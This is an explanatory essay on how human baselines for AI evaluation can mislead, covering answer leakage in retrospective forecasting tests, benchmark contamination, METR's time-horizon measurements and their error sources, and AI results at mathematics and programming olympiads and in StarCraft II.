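Developers still test forecasting systems on past events because waiting for future ones is slow. The system is supposed to know only what people knew on some earlier date. Paleka and colleagues found several ways this restriction fails.

Publishers often update a web page without changing its date. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, which the committee announced in October. Comments, advertisements and sidebars can also be newer than the article they surround, and search engines can't always determine when a page first appeared.

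A search engine's ranking can leak later information even when every page is correctly dated. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 brought up American politics, although the attack on the US Capitol came in 2021. By contrast, a search for "June 18" didn't bring up the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date. The ranking probably reflected what people later found important, but outsiders can't inspect how it works to confirm this.

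Some developers remove any article that mentions later events, but this can also make the test easier for the system. An article updated to report the outcome may originally have pointed to the opposite one. A person forecasting at the time could have read the original version and been misled, while the system never sees it.

Training data can also run past the date a developer states. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met on 15 November. Newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance, so the model could have guessed the date, and its answer doesn't prove a leak. The instructions a company gives its chatbot can also leak facts. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's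 stated cutoff.

A question can reveal its answer just by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer put the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer was known by then, it must be no.

Questions written from old news stories can give away their answers. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It answered four-option questions correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes/no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people had written before the events, the same method got only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for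 guessing.

Answers also leak into a human baseline collected after the event, because people remember the news. Nobody who followed the 2024 US election can now forecast it. A test on past events therefore has to use forecasts that people made at the time.

### Benchmarks with published answers

Any benchmark with answers on the internet has a similar problem, called contamination, because the training data may include the test. A developer can look for it by searching the training text for long runs of words from the test questions, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Someone without access to the training text can show a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Success suggests the model has memorised the question, but a model can fail and still remember the answer.

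A tester can estimate how many points the model gained from leaked answers, which neither check measures, by comparing its scores on old questions and equally difficult new ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 old questions right and 80% of 200 new ones. The estimated effect of contamination is 10 points, with a margin of error of about seven. If the new questions are harder, the estimate will be too high.

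In Microsoft's diagnosis test, a comparison of this kind suggested that memorised cases had little effect. The effect was much larger when ForecastBench deliberately gave models the market price, which is close to an answer. In paired runs on the same questions, having the price typically raised the models' scores by about 16 points on the Brier Index.

Meehl's conditions allow either side to have learned from past cases, so a model tested on new questions can be compared to a student who has studied past exam papers. Defenders of contaminated scores sometimes make the same comparison, but a model that has already seen the test questions is more like a student who has seen this year's exam in advance.

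Many real exams fall in between, because they reuse old problems with different numbers. Past papers then help both the model and the student, but the model may have read every paper ever published, while the student has worked through ten. The model's score would still be a reasonable guide to how it would do on next year's exam, but a weaker guide to how it would handle a problem unlike any in the old papers. The same is true, to a smaller extent, of a well-drilled student's score.

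### What the remedies cost

Asking about the future is the most reliable protection against leaked answers, but it delays results. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main leaderboard only after 50 days, and two years after the superforecasters made their forecasts, 33 of their 90 market questions were still open. Results therefore come first for short-term questions, and skill at these may not carry over to longer-term ones.

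Many questions about the same period can also depend on one event. In September 2024, a careful forecaster answering questions about American policy in 2025 would have allowed for either party winning the presidency. A reckless forecaster who assumed a Republican victory in every answer would have scored higher. If hundreds of systems enter, some will make the right assumption by luck, and one of them may rank first. Repeating the test in different periods makes this less likely, but takes even longer.

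Simultaneous submission gives people and AI systems access to the same news. It requires people to take part in every round, which is expensive, so they usually answer only a fraction of the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes Metaculus's series for offering just 48 questions for comparison with people. Even with 99 questions in spring 2026, the bots' score of −1.25 had a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. A model released the day after a round closes has to wait for the next round or be compared with an old human score.

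The third remedy is to freeze the sources, so that a system can search only an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Developers can then test a new model immediately and repeat the test exactly. *ForecastGym* (2026) is a benchmark meant to be both live and replayable. To keep later knowledge out of the search results, Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or a search model built before the events. These methods will often find less than a modern search, so the test may understate what the system could do with the live web.

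An archive also can't remove what a model learned in training. It is safest to test only on events after the model's release, but developers keep training on more recent data and releasing new models sooner, which leaves fewer past events to use.

Frozen sources work better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people, because the people could use the whole web when they made their recorded forecasts. A tester could narrow this gap in information by saving the pages people read. ForecastBench asked its superforecasters for their search terms and the URLs of useful pages, so a future round could archive those pages on the day they were used.

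## Time on long tasks: METR's human baselines

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, mostly uses people's times as its baseline instead of their scores. It times skilled professionals on software tasks and uses those times to measure what AI models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon therefore depends on who was timed, what they already knew and how METR treated those who gave up.

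### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks. A program scores every answer. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, takes eight hours.

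METR first has people attempt the tasks. The 2025 study used over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the 66 shortest tasks and in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, at the longer ones. (An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the rate 62%.) The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated them.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' success better.

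Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve for each model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*. The values of *h*, the time horizon, and *β*, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, are chosen to best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

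Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The models in the 2025 study had a similar gap.

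The curve averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The calculation leaves out the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's when it succeeds.

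In the 2025 study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A 27-hour horizon therefore applies to work that a program can mark.

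### Familiarity with the code

METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to the code they worked on, whereas someone who maintains a program knows where things are, which bugs have come up before and what the team wants.

Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a codebase matters by timing maintainers and contractors on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. A maintainer fixed a crash caused by a missing file path in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Correcting a statistical routine took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers overall.

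The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should usually have completed a five-minute job. But o1 and two other models failed to add the comments correctly in about 30 attempts. Those failures are less surprising if the job takes 93 minutes.

Contractors and models both lacked the maintainers' knowledge, so the comparison between them is nearly matched in that respect. But they struggled for different reasons. Contractors often had to ask what a tool was or remind themselves of a statistical technique. The models knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

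A software company deciding whether to give work to a model would want to compare the model with its own staff rather than with contractors. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on all of the company's work, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. That ratio comes from just four issues, and the difference is probably smaller on METR's main tasks because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours.

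Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes the shorter tasks look harder than they are. For tasks of a few seconds, where the overhead would have taken much longer than the work, METR timed its own employees in a purpose-built web app.

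### Pay, giving up and failed attempts

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. It wanted to time as many successful attempts as possible. But someone three hours into a task that was going badly could often expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and starting another.

When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the human baseliners as to the models, the baseliners had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. One might expect people with eight hours available to have a horizon of around eight hours.

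Read literally, this would mean that o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken METR's baseliners in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reject this reading because they think the incentives made the human figure artificially low. This seems right, but nobody knows what the figure would have been under better incentives. METR also uses the baseliners' times to measure the models, so it would be useful to know how many of the baseliners' failures were due to the pay and how many to the difficulty of the tasks.

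METR excluded failed attempts when calculating how long a task takes. Suppose five people try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four, and the other three give up after three hours. METR would record the task as taking two hours, the geometric mean of one and four. But after three hours only one of the five had finished, so the typical time must be more than three. A model that can do this task gets credit for a two-hour task, so its horizon comes out too low.

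Kwa and colleagues left the failures out for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time would have taken many more attempts per task, and many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the area. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded.

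Survival analysis can use failed attempts to help estimate how long a task takes. It was developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. If someone gives up after three hours, the method treats that as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. It normally assumes that people who give up would otherwise have needed about as long as those who were still working at that point. If people mostly quit when they could see that a task would take them all day, the method underestimates how long the task takes.

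*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A ten-hour horizon would become about 13 to 15 hours.

### Estimated and noisy times

By 2026 METR had expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of these had no usable human times, often because too few people had succeeded, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. These estimates are concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for assessing the newest models.

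Measured times are noisy too. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. A four-hour task could enter the data as one hour or twelve.

This noise doesn't simply cancel out, because the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. Suppose ten tasks all take four hours, but METR's recorded times for them range from two hours to eight. A model that can do four-hour work will complete some of the tasks recorded as eight hours, and the curve will show it doing eight-hour work.

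METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as taking eight, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

The small number of long tasks adds uncertainty. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, but according to *How to game the METR plot*, the suite contained just 14 tasks in that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on that suite was unreliable.

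### What an error is worth in months

ErnestScribbler also estimated that if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. If the newest tasks had an error of this size, a figure of 27 hours could correspond to a true value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

That is a large error for anyone who wants to know what a model can do today. It is much less important for predicting when models will reach a given level, because horizons are growing so fast. If they double every *D* months, then an error by a factor of *k* is worth *D* × log₂ *k* months of progress:

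| Error in the horizon | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times (failures counted, low end) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.47 times (failures counted, high end) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2.3 times (spread between people) | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| 18 times (largest gap between contractors and maintainers) | 15.0 | 29.2 |

If METR's horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon about a year later than the chart suggests, assuming the current pace continued.

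An error that changes every human time by the same factor doesn't affect how quickly the horizons double. Suppose three models released 3.6 months apart have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, the true horizons would be 1, 2 and 4 hours, and they would still double every 3.6 months.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose the leading measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 14.4 months, which is four doublings of 3.6 months each. If METR timed the one-hour tasks correctly but its 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, the horizon rose only eightfold, which is three doublings of 4.8 months each.

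An error in the doubling time affects long-range forecasts much more than a uniform error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release, starting from o1's horizon and using a doubling time of 218 days. If every horizon were half as long as measured, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

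Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Its human times are estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors took. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later improvement too steep. Horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

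METR's own trend may have a similar fault. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, raised this concern about the faster progress seen in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human baselines. If researchers' estimates of how long these tasks take humans were systematically too high or too low, the measured acceleration would be wrong too.

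The error would have to be large to account for all of the recent speed-up. In the example above, the doubling time would return to 7.2 months, roughly the pace measured in 2025, only if the 16-hour tasks really took people four hours. Individual estimates are sometimes wrong by that much, but it seems unlikely that nearly all the long ones are, and in the same direction. A smaller bias could still explain part of the speed-up.

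ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including those that counted failed attempts. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change would give a range of about 3.2 to 4.0 months. Kwa and colleagues had suspected that leaving out failures made long tasks in particular look too short, and therefore made progress look too slow, so the small change is reassuring.

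METR may have assigned its stronger baseliners to the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. If it did, those tasks took less time than they would have taken the people who did the easier ones, and the true pace of progress is faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of human time would not necessarily be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 models and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without improving much, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder.

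### Critics on both sides

Critics who think the horizons are too high mostly object that METR's tasks are easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on AI performance in research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's.

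Naam estimated these models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons METR had measured, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. Familiarity with the code could explain more of it. If the companies measure task length by how long their own staff would take, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers would predict a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a factor of roughly two to eight for everything else, such as vague instructions and goals that no program can check.

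METR largely accepts that such differences exist. In 2025, it found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. In later work, it found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

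Naam's claim about growth is more damaging if it is right. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would leave the trend intact, but slower internal growth would mean the gap is widening. Kwa and colleagues had found similar rates of improvement on their messier and tidier tasks, though even the messier ones had automatic scoring. Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, in which case the internal horizon would grow more slowly than the AI's ability.

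Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the reference group as a small and biased sample of the authors' peers. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. With faster baseliners, the same tasks would count as shorter and models' horizons would fall. Less skilled baseliners would have the opposite effect, so the criticism doesn't by itself show that the horizons are too high.

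The case that METR's time estimates are too low rests mainly on the failed attempts, and METR's replies to it are less convincing. Survival analysis doesn't treat a failure as proof that a task is impossible, so boredom and interruptions are weak objections to using it. Lack of expertise is a better objection, since a network security specialist who can't train a classifier tells us little about how long it takes someone who can.

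The known errors in METR's horizons may roughly cancel when models are compared with the people METR hired. Counting failures would multiply horizons by 1.28 to 1.47, while METR's best guess for the noise in task lengths would multiply the leading models' horizons by about 0.7. Together, these corrections would change a ten-hour horizon to between 9 and 10.3 hours. Both are uncertain and may overlap, so the close match is partly luck, but neither gives much reason to think METR's horizons are badly wrong as a comparison with skilled newcomers. The horizons are probably several times too high as a measure of how much of an experienced employee's work a model could take over.

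METR has put more weight on the trend than on any single horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, they raise every capable model's horizon together. This is a good reason to trust comparisons of models over several years, but a weaker reason to trust the newest model's horizon, which may depend on a handful of the longest tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon depended heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost the whole difference came from a few tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench. Answers to public tasks can leak into training data, but Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the results looked legitimate.

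### Scores over several time budgets

RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster or repairing a damaged language model. METR's other baseliners tried to reach a target as fast as possible, but RE-Bench's had eight hours to get the best score they could. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

To fit these problems into the time-horizon method, METR counts each as an eight-hour task and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. Each attempt by a model is scored only as a pass or a fail. On one problem, Opus 4.5 never passed and Opus 4.6 always did, which could reflect a very large improvement or a small one that crossed the pass mark.

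A more informative design keeps the scores and records how they rise with time. Here is an invented example, in which higher scores are better:

| Time allowed | Typical person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 50 |
| 8 hours | 60 | 60 |
| 32 hours | 90 | 65 |

The person and the model both take eight hours to reach 60, so with a pass mark of 60 the model would look about level with people. The full table shows that the model is far ahead after two hours, when it already scores 50, and far behind after 32. Evaluators can read across a row to see who does better in a given time, or down the columns to see how long each side needs for a given score.

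This would solve several of the problems with METR's baselines. Someone who does badly still gets a score, so there are no failures to leave out. Nobody gains by finishing early if pay depends on the score at the end of the allotted time. And the result doesn't depend on one person's estimate of how long a task ought to take.

METR recently used a comparison of this kind to measure how much researchers gain from better AI models. In the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a task similar to one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

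Score curves work only for tasks where partial success has value. Making a script run 20% faster is useful, but a bug that is 80% fixed may still crash the program. The evaluator also has to decide how to measure a model's time. In eight hours of clock time, a model could make dozens of short attempts at once and submit the best, while a person has to work through one idea after another. Limiting computing cost instead of clock time would give a different curve.

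Long time budgets also require many hours of skilled work. If two people each spent 32 hours on each of fifty tasks, the baseline would take 3,200 hours, more than all the attempts in METR's 2025 study combined. A curve based on newcomers would still not show how a maintainer would do, so an evaluator who wanted to measure that would need a separate curve for people who know the code.

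## Contests and games under a shared clock

Since 2025, AI systems have reached gold-medal scores in the leading student contests in mathematics and programming. Contests seem to fix most of the problems with human baselines. The questions are new, so nobody has seen the answers, and the human entrants have trained for years and badly want to win. Everyone gets the same number of hours, but a time limit doesn't control how many copies of a model work on one entry, or how fast each copy can read and act.

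### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, working alone with pen and paper. They must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35, the minimum for gold. Each system solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that 26 of the 630 students scored higher, five of them with perfect scores.

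*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the conditions for Google's entry. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects OpenAI's statements about its own entry.

| | Students | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
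| Aids | Pen and paper | A collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints | No tools or internet |
| Parallel work | None | Explored several solutions at once, number not given | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Grading | IMO coordinators | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree |

OpenAI said it tested its model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems under "the same rules as human contestants", which is true of the time limit and the tools. Google disclosed that it gave Gemini more help, including a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. Students also study old solutions, but they can't bring them into the exam. If Gemini could consult its collection while working, it was taking an open-book version of the test.

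Grading matters more than usual here because both scores were exactly at the gold threshold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. Shortly before the contest, Joseph Myers argued in the Lean community's chat archive (2025) that a proper comparison with human scores needs the mark schemes used for the students, which the IMO doesn't publish. OpenAI's graders didn't have those schemes. Google's did, but Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed only the answers and did not validate the system or the process that produced them.

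The 2025 problems were also a poor measure of ability. The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which was one of the hardest since 2000. A system that could barely solve the fifth problem and one that narrowly failed to solve the sixth would both have scored 35.

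A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three. An American investor also tried the problems on four other leading models and reported that each scored 42.

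The 2026 result has better controls than OpenAI's 2025 result, and it no longer depends on a single borderline point. It is still unclear how much parallel work went into each perfect paper.

### Many copies, one answer

The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, declined to comment on AI results unless the developers had disclosed their methods before the contest. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Tao imagines a team leader who changes the exam conditions for a country's six students. The leader might give them days instead of hours, reword the questions, hand out textbooks, let them work together or steer them away from dead ends. The leader might collect all six answers to each problem and submit only the best, or quietly withdraw the team if none was any good. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might then win gold reliably.

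Google's 2024 entry at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the system took two to three days to solve them. In 2025 the Luong and Lockhart entry worked from the official wording and finished within the contest's time limit.

Submitting only the best of several answers is harder to detect. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She argued that students' scores would probably rise too if they could do the same as a group.

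Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table uses *p* = 20% for each of the six IMO problems and ignores part marks.

| Attempts at each problem | Chance that at least one is right | Expected score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8 |
| 6 | 74% | 31 |
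| 10 | 89% | 37 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 42 |

With ten copies, the solver passes the 2025 gold threshold without getting any better at mathematics, and all ten can finish within the same nine hours. Even a single copy may do far more work than a student in that time. A model that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second would produce roughly 600,000 words in one four-and-a-half-hour session, about the length of *War and Peace*.

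The formula assumes that somebody will recognise the right answer. In an olympiad nobody tells the entrant which proof is correct, so the model has to judge its own work. If it picks one of its ten proofs at random, its chance is back to 20%. If it accepts 90% of correct proofs but also 10% of wrong ones, and submits a random proof from those it accepted, ten attempts give it about a 66% chance. More attempts hardly help, because out of every 100 it would accept 18 correct proofs and 8 wrong ones, so its chance cannot exceed 18 in 26, or 69%.

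OpenAI's model left the sixth problem blank, and Alexander Wei, who led the work, said it "knew" it didn't have a correct solution. A model that can reject its own bad proofs benefits much more from parallel attempts than one that can't.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model usually aren't, because they have the same training and tend to miss the same idea. A 20% average could mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, in which case ten copies raise that chance to 89%. It could also mean that the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, in which case a thousand copies would still solve one in five. Real models are somewhere in between, so the table gives an upper limit for a given average.

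The steps added around a model can matter as much as the number of copies run. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on newly released contests, reports that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO. According to Riehl, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no completely correct solutions there. But another group reported solving five of the six problems with the same model after adding many steps around it. Mowshowitz hadn't checked how much those steps helped, and Tao wanted that kind of detail in advance.

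### Programming contests

Contestants can recognise a right answer more easily in programming, because an automatic judge tests each program and reports whether it passed. At the World Finals of the ICPC, the top university programming contest, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Each rejected program adds 20 penalty minutes if the team later solves that problem, but penalties only break ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems.

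In September 2025, 139 teams attempted 12 programming problems at a contest in Baku, and AI systems attempted the same problems under the same five-hour limit. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Google had several agents propose programs, run them and revise them. OpenAI had GPT-5 and an experimental model write programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI's entry needed one submission for each of 11 problems and nine for the hardest. Those counts exclude any programs the models wrote and discarded before submitting.

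Both systems therefore had far more than the one computer that a team of three shares, so the comparison wasn't matched. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reports that Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team managed. Parallel work is a weaker objection on that problem, because the 139 teams were also working in parallel and the judge would have recognised a correct program from any of them. At the 2025 IMO, by contrast, five students had perfect scores, so the students as a group solved the problem that both companies' systems failed to solve.

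A human won a longer contest that summer. The heuristic final of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour, held in Tokyo in July, gave finalists ten hours to solve one problem, which was to plan the movements of robots on a grid. Such problems have too many possible solutions to check them all, so entrants keep improving their programs to get better scores. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won with about 1.81 trillion points, 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, which came second with 1.65 trillion.

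Entrants in this kind of contest can generate practice cases and measure a program's score before submitting it. Anyone who can run many copies of a model can therefore submit the best program the copies produce, with little risk of choosing a bad one. Dębiak won even though parallel attempts should be unusually effective under these rules.

After winning, he wrote that he had slept about ten hours in three days and was "barely alive". A model doesn't tire over a ten-hour contest, so fatigue probably reduced his margin. But the contest's length may also have helped him, because people often gain more than models from extra time, a pattern that also matters for long research tasks. A five-hour final would have tired him less but halved the time he had to find a better approach.

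An organiser could separate the two effects by splitting the ten hours over two days, as the IMO does with its nine. If people then did better relative to the model, the reason would probably be less fatigue, though thinking about the problem overnight could also have helped them. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI has since won a shorter AtCoder contest of the same type, in December 2025.

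### Faster hands and a wider view

A machine's speed lets it make more attempts at a mathematics problem, but in a real-time game it can directly decide who wins. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and fight without taking turns. Professionals click and type several hundred times a minute.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar system had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to nil each. DeepMind emphasised that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute and Komincz about 390, which made it look as if AlphaStar had won by making better decisions.

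Players and other critics replied that the average action rate was the wrong measure. Many of a professional's clicks are repeats that do nothing, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's could be useful. It could also save its actions for a battle. DeepMind had capped it at 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. If AlphaStar used all 50 in one second, it would briefly act at a rate of 3,000 a minute, moving wounded units out of range one at a time with perfect aim.

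The version of AlphaStar that won the ten games also had a wider view than its human opponents. It received information about everything its units could see anywhere on the map, while a person has to move the camera to see different parts. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game. That result fits the critics' argument, but it was one game against a system with only a week's training, so we can't tell from it how much the wider view had helped.

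DeepMind then tightened the limits. The version it described in *Nature* in October 2019 used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, counting camera movements. Playing anonymously on the game's European servers, it ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result is better evidence about strategy than ten straight wins over professionals, though less dramatic. The cap still didn't make the sides equal, since AlphaStar never misclicked and could select a unit, give an order and choose a target in a single action.

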